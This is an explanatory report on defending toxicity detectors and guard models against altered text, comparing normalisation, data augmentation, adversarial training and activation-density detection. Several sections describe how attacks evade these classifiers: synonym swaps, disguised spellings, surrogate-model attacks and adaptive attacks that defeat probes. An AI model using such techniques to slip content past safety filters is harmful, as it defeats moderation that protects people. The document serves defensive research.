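# White-box defences for toxicity detectors against altered text

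## Toxicity detectors, altered text and access to a model's internals

A toxicity detector is a model that labels text as toxic or harmless. News sites and social platforms use these models to sort comments for human moderators, and AI developers use them to clean training data and to screen chatbot inputs and outputs. Swapping a word or disguising a spelling can flip the label even though a human reader understands the text much as before. Some defences, known as black-box filtering, use only the texts and the labels the detector gives them. In a white-box defence, the defender reads or changes the numbers that the model computes to produce a label.

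For most of the past decade, the standard toxicity detector was the Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has offered for free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, puts its peak traffic at 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

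Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the instructions for labelling the training data were looser, because rudeness alone was enough. Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, which Jigsaw normalised against a dataset that was half toxic. The score is therefore the model's confidence that a comment is toxic, assuming an even split that hardly any real comment section has. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the comment is severe. Users must also choose a cut-off, and researchers have often done so study by study, without giving reasons.

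Perspective's weights are not public, so research on internals uses open models. Many of these are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or of its close relative RoBERTa. Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on labelled examples, here with a small classification layer added on top. According to *LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), these classifiers rose before the era of large language models, and guard models have been the dominant approach since. A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters compared with BERT's 110 million, does this by generating the word "safe" or "unsafe". The older classifiers are still in use. *HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight popular hate speech detectors, and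 most of the open ones were built on BERT or RoBERTa.

### The Jigsaw and ToxiGen datasets

Much of the work on repairing detectors relies on two very different collections of text. One is "Jigsaw", a name that usually refers to a set of about 2 million human-written comments from Civil Comments, a commenting plug-in. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "civil_comments"*, the comments date from 2015 to 2017 and appeared on roughly 50 English-language news sites. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), researchers at Jigsaw, added toxicity ratings from crowd workers and, for 450,000 comments, labels for the identities mentioned in the text. The toxicity label is the fraction of annotators who marked the comment as toxic, so converting it to a yes-or-no label requires a threshold, commonly one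 half.

The name causes some confusion because Jigsaw's *Research* page also lists a separate set of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (Furniturewala and Zubiaga, 2025) describes its Jigsaw sample as Wikipedia comments, but the sample almost certainly comes from Civil Comments, because the paper cites the Civil Comments competition and uses the same kind of identity labels.

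*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half of them toxic, all written by the language model GPT-3. The researchers collected hostile and neutral example sentences about each group and had GPT-3 continue the lists in the same vein. Of the resulting statements, 98.2% contain no slurs, swearwords or other explicit profanity, so a detector can't rely much on single words. Most of the labels are based on the kind of prompt used, and no human has checked them. In the subset that people did review, annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic examples to be hate speech, which suggests that most labels are right but some are wrong.

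### Evasion and false alarms

A perturbed input is text that someone has altered so that the detector's classification changes but a reader can still understand it. Some alterations change individual characters. In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) give repeated letters and look-alike symbols as typical examples and stress that users keep inventing new ones. Other alterations replace a word with a near-synonym, or leave the original sentence intact and add text around it.

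Furniturewala and Zubiaga's detector correctly classified the harmless sentence "the immigration system in the USA is full of absurdities" as non-toxic, but flagged it as toxic after a substitution changed "USA" to "us". The error may have occurred partly because lower-case "us" is also a pronoun, but few human readers would be confused by the change.

Evasion means that a toxic text passes as harmless, which does not happen in this example. A false alarm means that the detector flags a harmless text. Hartvigsen and colleagues treated these as separate aims when they generated a deliberately hard part of ToxiGen. They steered GPT-3 towards toxic sentences with low toxicity scores and harmless sentences with high ones. Other researchers pool the two, counting both as successful attacks.

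When attack results pool toxic and harmless comments, most of the reported successes can be false alarms. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attacked 7,400 Jigsaw comments, of which only 583 were toxic, and succeeded 5,026 times against their BERT detector. Even if every toxic comment got through, at least 4,443 of those successes (88%) were harmless comments that the detector now flagged. A harasser gains from evading the detector, but it is much harder to see who would alter their own harmless comment to get it removed. False alarms still matter, since ordinary wording can trigger the same weakness by accident. In texts that no attacker had altered, Shen and colleagues found that Perspective correctly labelled 81.5% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's, which they attributed partly to the swear words GPT-4 often used for emphasis.

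### From a sentence to a score

BERT, RoBERTa and Llama Guard 2 are all transformers, a neural network design that processes all the words of a text in parallel. When a BERT detector is given the immigration sentence, software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special marker in front. For each token, the model then looks up an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that initially describes the token, and adds information about the token's position.

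The embeddings pass through 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, parallel units that move information between tokens. For every token *i*, a head computes a positive weight αᵢⱼ for each token *j*, and these weights sum to 1. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a transformed version of token *j*'s current numbers. One head might carry information from "absurdities" to "system", and another from "system" to the marker at the front. A small network then processes each token on its own, and the layer adds its results to each token's existing numbers. After the twelfth layer, the classification layer turns the front marker's numbers into a score between 0 and 1.

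BERT has 144 attention heads, as does the commonly used version of RoBERTa. Llama Guard 2 has 1,024, in 32 layers of 32. It has no separate classification layer and instead converts the numbers at the last position into a probability for each possible next word, including "safe" and "unsafe". In both designs, replacing "USA" with "us" initially changes only a small part of the input. The attention heads spread the difference to other positions, layer by layer, and it can become large enough to move the score across the cut-off.

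The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on another model's activations. The simplest version is linear and easy to work through by hand. Imagine a layer that produces just two numbers per token, and a text of three tokens with activations (3, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 0.5). Averaging over the tokens gives (2, 0.5). Suppose that training has produced the weights (1.2, −0.8) and that the probe flags anything above 1.5. The score is

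1.2 × 2 + (−0.8) × 0.5 = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2.0,

so the probe flags the text. If an altered spelling moves the average to (1.4, 0.9), the score becomes 1.68 − 0.72 = 0.96 and the text passes. Real probes work in the same way with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Jiao and colleagues, for instance, average over tokens like this and fit one linear probe per layer.

Some shifts do not change the score. Adding (0.8, 1.2) to the original average changes the score by 0.96 − 0.96 = 0, so this probe cannot detect the shift, though a second probe with different weights could. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about toxicity, but the model's own verdict may depend on something else. To find out what the verdict depends on, researchers have to intervene in the computation.

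### Four uses of the internals

The common defence against altered text is adversarial training, which adds such text to the training data and makes little use of the detector's internals. Access to activations makes other defences possible.

One white-box defence is to flag altered inputs. Even if an altered input fools the detector, its activations may differ from those of ordinary text. A defender can model ordinary activations and set aside inputs that fall far outside the model. Whether this works better than using the text alone is an open question. *RTD-Guard* (2026) describes a black-box method that scored best in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and attack, in a comparison that included two white-box estimators of this kind. The tests covered word-level attacks on general text classification, such as sorting news by topic, so the results apply only loosely to toxicity detection.

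A defender can also find the parts of the model that an attack exploits and repair them. Furniturewala and Zubiaga do this by zero-ablation, setting the output of one attention head to zero and measuring how the errors change. This kind of repair is attractive because it needs no retraining.

Other defences leave the existing detector unchanged and train a new one on a model's internals. Jiao and colleagues propose fitting a small classifier to activations from all layers of a general-purpose language model, without changing the model's weights. They argue that guard models discard useful information from earlier layers because they use only the last layer's output.

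Finally, access to internals lets auditors examine what a detector responds to. In Jigsaw's early evaluations, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic because it named an identity. Tests from outside can measure such disparities across groups but cannot trace them to a cause. Hartmann and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of the field's long dependence on Perspective, whose model and training data researchers could not inspect. With access to activations, an auditor can look for the internal features behind a score, for example with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a larger number of simpler components.

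### Counting the errors

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered texts that a detector labels correctly. It depends heavily on the mix of texts. The BERT detector that Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained on Jigsaw reached 94.88% on comments in their natural proportions, with 7.9% toxic, but only 78.35% on a test set that was half toxic. If the detector's error rates for toxic and for harmless comments are the same in both sets, these two figures are enough to work out roughly what it does with 1,000 comments in natural proportions:

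| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 46 | 33 | 79 |
| Harmless | 19 | 902 | 921 |

Accuracy is (46 + 902) / 1,000, or 94.8%, but a detector that flagged nothing would reach 92.1%. This detector misses about four in ten toxic comments even without an attack. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags, is 19 / 921, or about 2%. At Perspective's peak volume, with the same mix of toxic and harmless texts, it would flag 9.5 million harmless texts every day.

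All these counts depend on the operating threshold, the score above which the detector flags a text. A lower threshold catches more toxic comments but also raises more false alarms. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful text scores above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two toxic texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Borkan and colleagues prefer such measures for comparing models because the choice of threshold can drastically change the result. A platform still has to choose a threshold, and two detectors with equal AUROC may perform very differently at the false-positive rate the platform can accept.

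Adversarial accuracy is the share of a set of perturbed inputs that a detector labels correctly, and it depends heavily on how researchers build the set. Furniturewala and Zubiaga keep the altered texts that fooled the detector, which is why their four BERT and RoBERTa detectors initially score between 0.06% and 0.21%. Random guessing would score about 50% on the same texts. At least 88% of the texts in the set for BERT and Jigsaw are harmless, so a detector that flagged nothing would score at least 88%. A detector can therefore have high adversarial accuracy even if it no longer detects toxicity, and this would be hard to see from its accuracy on unaltered Jigsaw texts in their natural mix of toxic and harmless.

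### The attacker's access and the defender's

"White-box" describes a person's access to a model, and the attacker and defender may have different access. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the detector's internals. Furniturewala and Zubiaga use a white-box attack that calculates which direction to shift the embeddings to increase the detector's error, shifts them slightly, and then substitutes the nearest real tokens. This requires the model's weights, which anyone can obtain for an open model such as Llama Guard 2.

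A platform that keeps its detector private has an advantage because only it can read the activations, but the size of that advantage is less clear. Shen and colleagues trained local copies of detectors on the detectors' answers to queries, then used the copies to prepare altered texts. This made the attack 13 to 21 times more efficient, with an acceptable drop in success rate. The copy probably has to closely resemble the detector, since texts that Furniturewala and Zubiaga had altered to fool BERT and RoBERTa rarely fooled Llama Guard 2, with success rates of at most 15%.

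In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the defence in place rather than the undefended model. Suppose a platform adds the two-number probe described above to its detector. An attacker who learns of it can search for wording that lowers both scores at once, and because the probe is only a weighted sum, the search is hardly more difficult than against the detector alone. A defence may therefore stop very few new altered texts even if it stops all existing ones.

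Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured their repaired detectors on texts that they had altered to fool the originals. Switching off a head undid the effect of many of those alterations, but this doesn't establish whether the same attack would succeed if someone ran it afresh on the repaired detector, with 143 other heads still active. To find out, a test would have to give the attacker the repaired model and measure how often the attack succeeds.

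## Training a detector on disguised spellings

A platform can defend a toxicity detector against altered text without reading its activations. It can clean up each text before classification, add disguised examples to the training data, or repeatedly attack the detector and train it on the attacks that succeed. A white-box defence is only worth the extra work if it does better than these methods.

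### Text normalisation

Text normalisation turns disguised spellings back into ordinary ones before the detector classifies the text. This helps because the software usually keeps a common word like "hate" as a single token, but splits "h @ t e" into fragments that rarely occurred together in training.

*Baszta* (Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski, 2026) describes a normaliser that replaces Greek and Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble, closes up spaced-out words, shortens runs of repeated letters, and turns digits and symbols back into letters. In an English example, if someone wrote "h @ t е е е" with the last three letters in Cyrillic, the normaliser would swap in Latin letters and then produce "h@teee", "h@te" and finally "hate". It leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers unchanged.

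Górski and colleagues tried this on a Polish detector with 124 million parameters, using 520 harmful prompts and six kinds of disguise. They report F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are toxic) and recall (the share of toxic texts that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On the 1,000 comments in the table, the BERT detector has a precision of 46/65, or 0.71, and a recall of 46/79, or 0.58. Its F1 is therefore only 0.64, although its accuracy is 94.8%. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category of harm.

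On plain text, the Polish detector had a macro F1 of 0.496. The six disguises lowered it to 0.405 on average, and the normaliser raised it to 0.473, recovering about three quarters of the loss. After normalisation, look-alike letters had no effect. The normaliser did worst on text that combined several disguises, with an F1 of 0.426.

Górski and colleagues call this test partly a closed loop, because the normaliser reverses disguises that they had applied themselves. All 520 prompts were harmful, so the test also doesn't measure how often normalisation garbles a harmless text and triggers a false alarm. Some disguises can't be reversed safely. For instance, the normaliser does not restore missing Polish accents, and it would often have to guess, because "łaska" (grace) without its accent is spelled the same as "laska" (walking stick). Normalisation also can't undo a swapped word, because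 the new word is already spelled correctly.

### KOTOX: pairs of plain and disguised sentences

Data augmentation teaches the detector to classify disguised text without first removing the disguise. The defender disguises labelled texts, keeps their labels and trains the detector on them. This requires choosing which disguises to include. The most careful attempt at this for toxicity is KOTOX, a Korean dataset that Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) present in *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*.

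Korean is easy to disguise because each written syllable is a block of two or three letters, and a writer can change one letter while keeping roughly the same sound or shape. The 17 rules in KOTOX fall into five categories and are based on patterns that experts in Korean linguistics found in disguised text from sites such as Agoda, Booking.com and Google Maps. The last column of the table gives the error rate of one detector, HateBERT, after training on KOTOX. Every text combines several rules, so the rows overlap.

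| What the rules change | Rules | English equivalent | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8 | crazy cat → krazy kat | 27% |
| Appearance | 3 | hate speech → h@te sp33ch | 29% |
| Script or language | 3 | see you tomorrow → see you mañana | 29% |
| Order and spacing | 2 | funny sentence → fnuny sentnece | 35% |
| Added symbols | 1 | what a fool → what °♡ a 《fool》 | 36% |

The disguised sentences come from an older dataset in which a language model had rewritten neutral Korean sentences as toxic ones. Three annotators checked 7,555 of these pairs, and 2,294 remained after filtering. A program then makes three disguised versions of each pair, using two, three and four rules, for a total of 6,882 disguised pairs. It draws each rule at random and applies it to both the neutral and the toxic sentence. If the result is invalid or the rule conflicts with an earlier one, the program draws another.

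Both the toxic and the non-toxic sentences need to be disguised, because if only the toxic ones had odd spellings, a detector could score well by flagging odd spellings. The disguised texts remain readable to people. Three native speakers restored 500 of them and scored 82 out of 100 for character overlap with the originals, while a language model the team had fine-tuned for the task scored 36.

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned three existing toxicity detectors on plain sentences, on disguised ones, or on both. The table shows F1 out of 100.

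| Fine-tuning data | HateBERT, plain | HateBERT, disguised | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, disguised | XLM-R, plain | XLM-R, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.56 | 36.28 | 33.29 | 33.61 | 79.28 | 56.80 |
| Plain | 76.69 | 65.88 | 91.86 | 69.98 | 95.06 | 53.66 |
| Disguised | 77.19 | 71.65 | 92.02 | 84.97 | 96.30 | 89.57 |
| Both | 78.44 | 71.32 | 92.68 | 86.94 | 96.16 | 88.13 |

The first row is a poor baseline because HateBERT, for example, was trained on English, so its low score mostly reflects the change of language. It is fairer to compare training on plain Korean with training on disguised Korean. Training on disguised Korean raises RoBERTa's F1 on disguised text by 15 points without lowering it on plain text. HateBERT gains about 6 points. The very large gain reported for XLM-R, a multilingual model, is unreliable because the figures for plain training contain an error.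 The appendix gives a standard deviation of 47.56 points around a mean of 95.06, which is impossible when no run can score above 100.

The test sentences are new, but their disguises come from the same 17 rules as the training data. Lee and colleagues did not hold back a rule to test the detectors on an unfamiliar kind of disguise. They did collect 144 disguised reviews from websites, and language models trained on KOTOX were better at restoring these to standard Korean than the same models given five examples in the prompt. This suggests that the rules resemble the disguises people actually use, but it doesn't test toxicity detection.

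The errors also suggest that normalisation and augmentation complement each other. Added symbols caused the most classification mistakes, but the fine-tuned language models removed them almost perfectly. The opposite holds when a writer translates a Korean word into Japanese or English and spells the result in Korean letters. The result contains no visible alteration for a normaliser to reverse, so the detector has to learn such words from examples.

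### False alarms on disguised harmless text

F1 doesn't show whether a detector's remaining errors are misses or false alarms. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report the two separately in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, which describes a small guard model for Russian and English. Like Lee and colleagues, they disguised both harmful and harmless training texts, using eight transformations. They also matched harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology.

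The guard wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests in plain text and 26.2% of those typed in the wrong keyboard layout. For example, a Russian speaker who forgets to switch the keyboard from English types "ghbdtn" instead of "привет" ("hello"). The guard made these errors even though its training data included harmless examples of this disguise. Because people type this way by accident, a platform that blocked every flagged message would block many harmless ones. A normaliser could probably convert the layout back with a simple table of keys, but the released guard does not include one.

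### RoBERTa-OTA and random noise

Abusaqer and Saquer (2026), in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, changed the detector's design instead of its training data. Their model adds an ontology, a formal description of the concepts in a field and how they relate. It has five nodes, one for each category of hate speech in the dataset: age, ethnicity, gender, religion and other. Each node is described by six numbers, which indicate, for example, whether the category targets a religious belief. A graph network turns these into 32 numbers by combining those of linked nodes. The model appends the result to RoBERTa's 768 numbers for the tweet, and a classifier assigns the tweet to one of the five categories.

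In a test on 3,000 tweets with random noise, deleting 15% of the characters lowered plain RoBERTa's F1 by 21.32 points to 76.17%, while RoBERTa-OTA scored 79.64%. With 15% extra characters inserted, the scores were 81.20% and 85.82%, respectively. RoBERTa-OTA was already about one point ahead on clean text, so its advantage in robustness is roughly 2.4 points for deletion and 3.6 for insertion.

Abusaqer and Saquer credit the ontology for the gain, but their equations make this hard to believe. The tweet never enters the graph network, whose input is the same 30 numbers every time. Every node also has a link to every other node and to itself, all with a weight of 1/5, so the first step replaces all five nodes with the same average. After training, the 32 extra numbers are the same for every tweet, so they can't help the classifier distinguish one tweet from another. The gain more likely comes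 from an additional attention layer applied to the text. Testing a version without the graph would have shown whether the graph contributes, but the paper does not include one.

The dataset has no harmless category either, so an error means that the model mistook one kind of hate speech for another, and an F1 of 76% does not mean that a quarter of hateful tweets would pass as harmless. Slang substitution was also too weak to be a useful test, because it left both models' scores practically unchanged at every level.

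Random noise is a much easier test than a deliberate attack. Noise alters important and unimportant words alike. Deleting 15% of characters at random leaves a six-letter word intact with a probability of 0.85⁶, or 38%, so some of the words that mark a tweet as toxic usually survive. An attacker would target those words, and could also try many different alterations. If a random alteration fools a detector one time in ten, its accuracy on a noise test would be 90%, but an attacker with 50 independent tries would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%.

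### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the defender plays the attacker. The full procedure is a loop. The defender trains the detector, attacks it, adds the successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. Because the new detector has new weak spots, the defender then attacks that one, and so on. If F is the detector, L its error on a text x with label y, and A the attack, training looks for the F that minimises the average of

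L(F(x), y) + λ L(F(x′), y), where x′ = A(F, x, y).

The weight λ sets how much the altered text x′ counts compared with the original. The attack depends on F, whereas ordinary augmentation uses the same disguises whatever the detector's weaknesses. A faster variant skips the search for real words and shifts the embeddings in the direction that increases the error. It uses the model's gradients but doesn't require understanding what the model's parts do.

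Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) at Amazon Web Services applied the idea to toxicity in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*. Their attack, ToxicTrap, starts from a toxic text that the detector flags correctly. It replaces each word in turn with a placeholder and measures how much the score changes, to find the words that matter most. Starting with the most important word, it tries near-synonyms and small misspellings, discarding candidates that change the part of speech or alter the meaning too much, until the detector classifies the text as harmless. Changing "The village idiot" to "The village douche" lowered one detector's toxicity score from 92.83% to 0.066%. After adversarial training, the altered text scored 86.84%.

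Before adversarial training, ToxicTrap succeeded against 99.27% of the Jigsaw comments it attacked, changing only about 7% of the words and using 48 queries on average. (The paper describes these as Wikipedia comments, but with 1.85 million of them they are probably from Civil Comments.) After adversarial training, the success rate was 60.28%, and the attack needed twice as many queries and changed 13% of the words. For a detector of offensive tweets, the rate fell from 72.23% to 11.17%. F1 on unaltered text did not fall in either case.

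These rates come from fresh attacks on the retrained detectors, and a determined harasser would still have a good chance of evading detection on Jigsaw. The team ran only a short version of the loop, with one round of attacks followed by more training, and further rounds might have helped.

Some of ToxicTrap's successes are questionable. In one tweet, it changed "shitty arena tour" to "lousy arena tour". The detector classified the new version as non-toxic, and many readers would agree. Training on such examples with the label "toxic" probably teaches a detector to flag mild criticism.

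### The charge that retraining is reactive

Furniturewala and Zubiaga, citing Bespalov and colleagues, call existing defences "reactive rather than proactive" because each new kind of attack requires more training. The Polish detector offers some support. Its training data included look-alike letters, digits for letters and missing accents, and without the normaliser these disguises lowered its macro F1 by 2, 8 and 1 points. Spaced-out words and repeated letters, which were not among the training disguises, lowered it by 9 and 20 points. Those two may be harder to handle, but one would also expect this pattern if a detector mostly learns the disguises in its training data.

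Bespalov and colleagues found that training a detector on some attacks can also protect it against others. They trained the tweet detector on five attacks adapted from earlier research, then tested it against a sixth, ToxicTrap. ToxicTrap succeeded only 6.08% of the time, although the detector's F1 on unaltered tweets dropped from 0.730 to 0.685. But ToxicTrap resembles several of the five attacks, which draw on the same list of near-synonyms or make the same kinds of misspelling. An attack that alters text in a different way could succeed much more often.

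The disadvantage of a reactive defence depends on how quickly people invent disguises and how much work the defender needs to do in response. Adding a rule to a normaliser requires no training, and the rule for repeated letters recovered 18 of the 20 points that the Polish detector had lost. Retraining a detector the size of BERT on a few thousand sentences also takes little compute, though an 8-billion-parameter guard needs more. A defender who collects disguises from real users, as Lee and colleagues did, trains the detector against what people do rather than what an algorithm could find. The same data improved three different detectors without requiring a theory of how any of them worked.

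Furniturewala and Zubiaga's repair also starts from a known attack. They find the attention heads to switch off by running the detector on altered texts that have already fooled it, so a new kind of attack might exploit different heads and require a new search. Their method avoids retraining, but in their own comparison on ToxiGen, ordinary data augmentation worked better.

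## Spotting altered text from a classifier's hidden features

Flagging texts with unusual activations doesn't require knowing the attack in advance, unlike normalisation, data augmentation and adversarial training, which all start from known disguises or attacks. In *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022) adapted this idea from image recognition to detect swapped words. They reasoned that the classifier puts an altered text in the wrong class even though it doesn't closely resemble the texts that belong there, so its activations should fall in a sparsely populated region. Their method needs the classifier's training texts but no altered ones.

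### Density and the Mahalanobis distance

The method uses a text's features, the 768 numbers that BERT or RoBERTa passes to its classification layer. Yoo and colleagues assume that within each class *k*, such as harmless comments, the features *z* follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions:

p(z | k) = (2π)^(−P/2) |Σₖ|^(−1/2) exp(−½ dₖ²), where dₖ² = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ).

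Here P is the number of dimensions and μₖ is the class mean. The covariance matrix Σₖ describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together, and |Σₖ| is its determinant. The density falls as the Mahalanobis distance dₖ grows, where dₖ measures how far a text lies from the mean relative to the class's spread in that direction.

Suppose that harmless comments have only two features, with a mean of (4, 4). Each feature has a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4, so the two tend to rise and fall together. For a comment whose features differ from the mean by *a* and *b*, the formula becomes

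d² = (5a² − 8ab + 5b²) / 9.

A comment at (7, 7) has a = 3 and b = 3, so d² = (45 − 72 + 45) / 9 = 2 and d is 1.4. A comment at (7, 1) has a = 3 and b = −3, so d² = (45 + 72 + 45) / 9 = 18 and d is 4.2. Both comments are the same straight-line distance from the mean, but the one at (7, 1) breaks the usual pattern, and the density there is about 3,000 times lower than at (7, 7). If harmless comments followed this Gaussian exactly, 10% of them would have a distance above 2.15, and a threshold there would flag (7, 1) and pass (7, 7).

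The calculation fails with 768 features. Yoo and colleagues found that the training texts hardly vary in some directions, with variances of around 10⁻¹². The distance divides by the variance, so a meaningless deviation in such a direction can outweigh all the others. They therefore reduce the features to 100 with kernel principal component analysis. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps the straight directions along which the texts vary most. The kernel form works from similarities between texts and can also capture curved patterns.

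Odd training texts also distort the estimates by pulling the mean towards them and inflating the covariance. To prevent this, the method searches each class for the subset of texts whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, roughly the tightest cluster, and estimates the mean and covariance from that subset alone. With the default setting and 4,000 training texts in a class, the subset contains 51% of them.

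Fitting all this takes about 25 seconds. The classifier labels each new text as usual, and the method then computes the density of the text's features under the chosen class. If an altered toxic comment passes as harmless, the method therefore compares it with ordinary harmless comments. The method flags any text whose density is too low.

### Looking for rare words instead

In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) had already found a way to detect swapped words without reading activations. They noticed that attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. When an attack called PWWS altered film reviews, the words it removed typically appeared about 1,000 times in the training data, and their replacements about 80 times.

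The word-frequency method reverses this by replacing each rare word with its most common near-synonym. It then measures how far the classifier's confidence falls in the label it gave before the replacement. In one example, the PWWS attack changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy", changing the classifier's prediction from 99.9% positive to 56.3% negative. The method restored "smart" and "sweet", and the prediction returned to 99.9% positive. Confidence in "negative" fell by 56 points, so the method would flag the altered review at any threshold below that.

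This method requires only the classifier's scores, word counts, a source of synonyms and some altered texts for deciding which words count as rare. It is weak against disguised spellings. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) leaves it out of tests on character-level attacks because synonyms for misspelled words are hard to find. The density method does not have this limitation, and Yoo and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 against one character-level attack.

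### Detection rates on reviews and news

To compare the two methods, Yoo and colleagues built a benchmark from four datasets, four classifiers and four attacks. The classifiers are BERT, RoBERTa and two older designs, but the paper gives detection results only for the first two. The attacks TextFooler and PWWS swap important words for synonyms, while BAE uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. The fourth attack, TF-adjusted, is a version of TextFooler with stricter limits on changes in meaning. It rarely works, with a success rate of 11% on IMDB reviews compared with 99% for TextFooler.

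The table shows the percentage of successful alterations that each method caught for BERT, with each method's threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of unaltered texts. The first figure is for the density method and the second for the word-frequency method.

| Dataset | Median words | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 161 | 96.6 / 84.6 | 87.8 / 88.2 | 93.8 / 62.1 | 98.8 / 72.6 |
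| Yelp restaurant reviews | 152 | 97.9 / 84.6 | 92.7 / 88.9 | 97.1 / 62.4 | 99.8 / 79.7 |
| AG-News, news by topic | 44 | 95.8 / 82.4 | 88.7 / 91.0 | 96.6 / 64.3 | 98.2 / 63.8 |
| SST-2, short film reviews | 16 | 66.1 / 60.8 | 54.3 / 79.9 | 48.0 / 34.7 | too few texts |

(The paper's text defines this rate as the share of flagged texts that are altered, but the F1 scores only make sense if it is the share of altered texts that the method flags.)

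The density method had a higher AUROC than the word-frequency method in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. Most of its success comes from reducing the number of features. Against TextFooler on SST-2, a Gaussian fitted to the raw features caught 33.3% of altered texts, compared with 61.3% with the reduced features and 66.1% with the outlier-resistant estimate. The word-frequency method did better only against some PWWS attacks, which often use rare words.

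None of the four datasets concerns toxicity. SST-2 is probably the closest in length to a tweet or a ToxiGen statement, and the density method missed between a third and a half of the altered texts in it. Yoo and colleagues suggest that short sentences may be the reason.

A false-positive rate of 10% is also very high for a comment section. If 10 of every 1,000 comments were altered, a method that caught all 10 would also flag 99 unaltered ones. This problem is hidden in the benchmark's main results, which come from sets with roughly equal numbers of altered and unaltered texts. In a version with about one altered text for every nine unaltered ones, the density method still caught 98.8% of the alterations made by TF-adjusted on IMDB, but its F1 fell from 95.0 to 73.7.

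Later black-box work has removed most of the advantage of reading the activations. *RTD-Guard* uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot replaced words, to pick out the five most suspicious tokens, then hides them and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. On AG-News, it caught 98.1% of PWWS alterations and processed 2,444 texts in 35 seconds, while the density method caught 89.7% and took 64 seconds. The density method did better only against TF-adjusted on IMDB. The comparison did not include SST-2, so it doesn't show which method works better on very short texts.

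### Altered texts that look ordinary

Attack programs normally stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the altered text close to the boundary between the classes. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *ADDMU* that the density method mostly caught these borderline cases and often missed altered texts that the classifier had mislabelled with high confidence.

They tested this by letting the attacks continue until the classifier was at least 90% confident in the wrong label. With the false-positive rate still at 10%, the density method's detection rate against TextFooler fell from 62.9% to 31.9% on SST-2 and from 72.0% to 31.5% on Yelp. The word-frequency method hardly changed on SST-2 (62.9% to 61.8%) and improved on Yelp (67.1% to 72.2%), since it relies on rare words and a longer attack may introduce more of them. The starting figure for Yelp is much lower than the 97.9% that Yoo and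 colleagues reported, so the size of the drop is more useful than the absolute rates.

Yin and colleagues are too harsh in describing the density method as worse than random guessing on such texts. Their benchmark for guessing is an F1 of 50, but flagging 10% of texts at random would give about 17. On Yelp, the method's detection rate more than halved, but its AUROC fell only from 0.896 to 0.827.

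Yoo and colleagues ran a similar adaptive attack on IMDB reviews and reported only AUROC, which fell from 0.977 to 0.947 for BERT and from 0.986 to 0.929 for RoBERTa. Fine-tuning the classifiers on 80 altered texts from the original attacks recovered some of the loss. Yoo and colleagues concede that an attacker with full access to the model can evade the method, but argue that the resulting texts have so many errors that people or other filters would notice them. At the 90% level, however, the damage seems slight. When Yin and colleagues asked people to rate how well altered SST-2 sentences preserved the original meaning, the average was 3.90 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for the ordinary attacks.

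Attacks on toxicity detectors may, without any special effort, produce texts that a density method could easily miss. For instance, when Bespalov and colleagues changed "idiot" to "douche", the detector was almost certain that the altered text was harmless. One example doesn't show how common this is.

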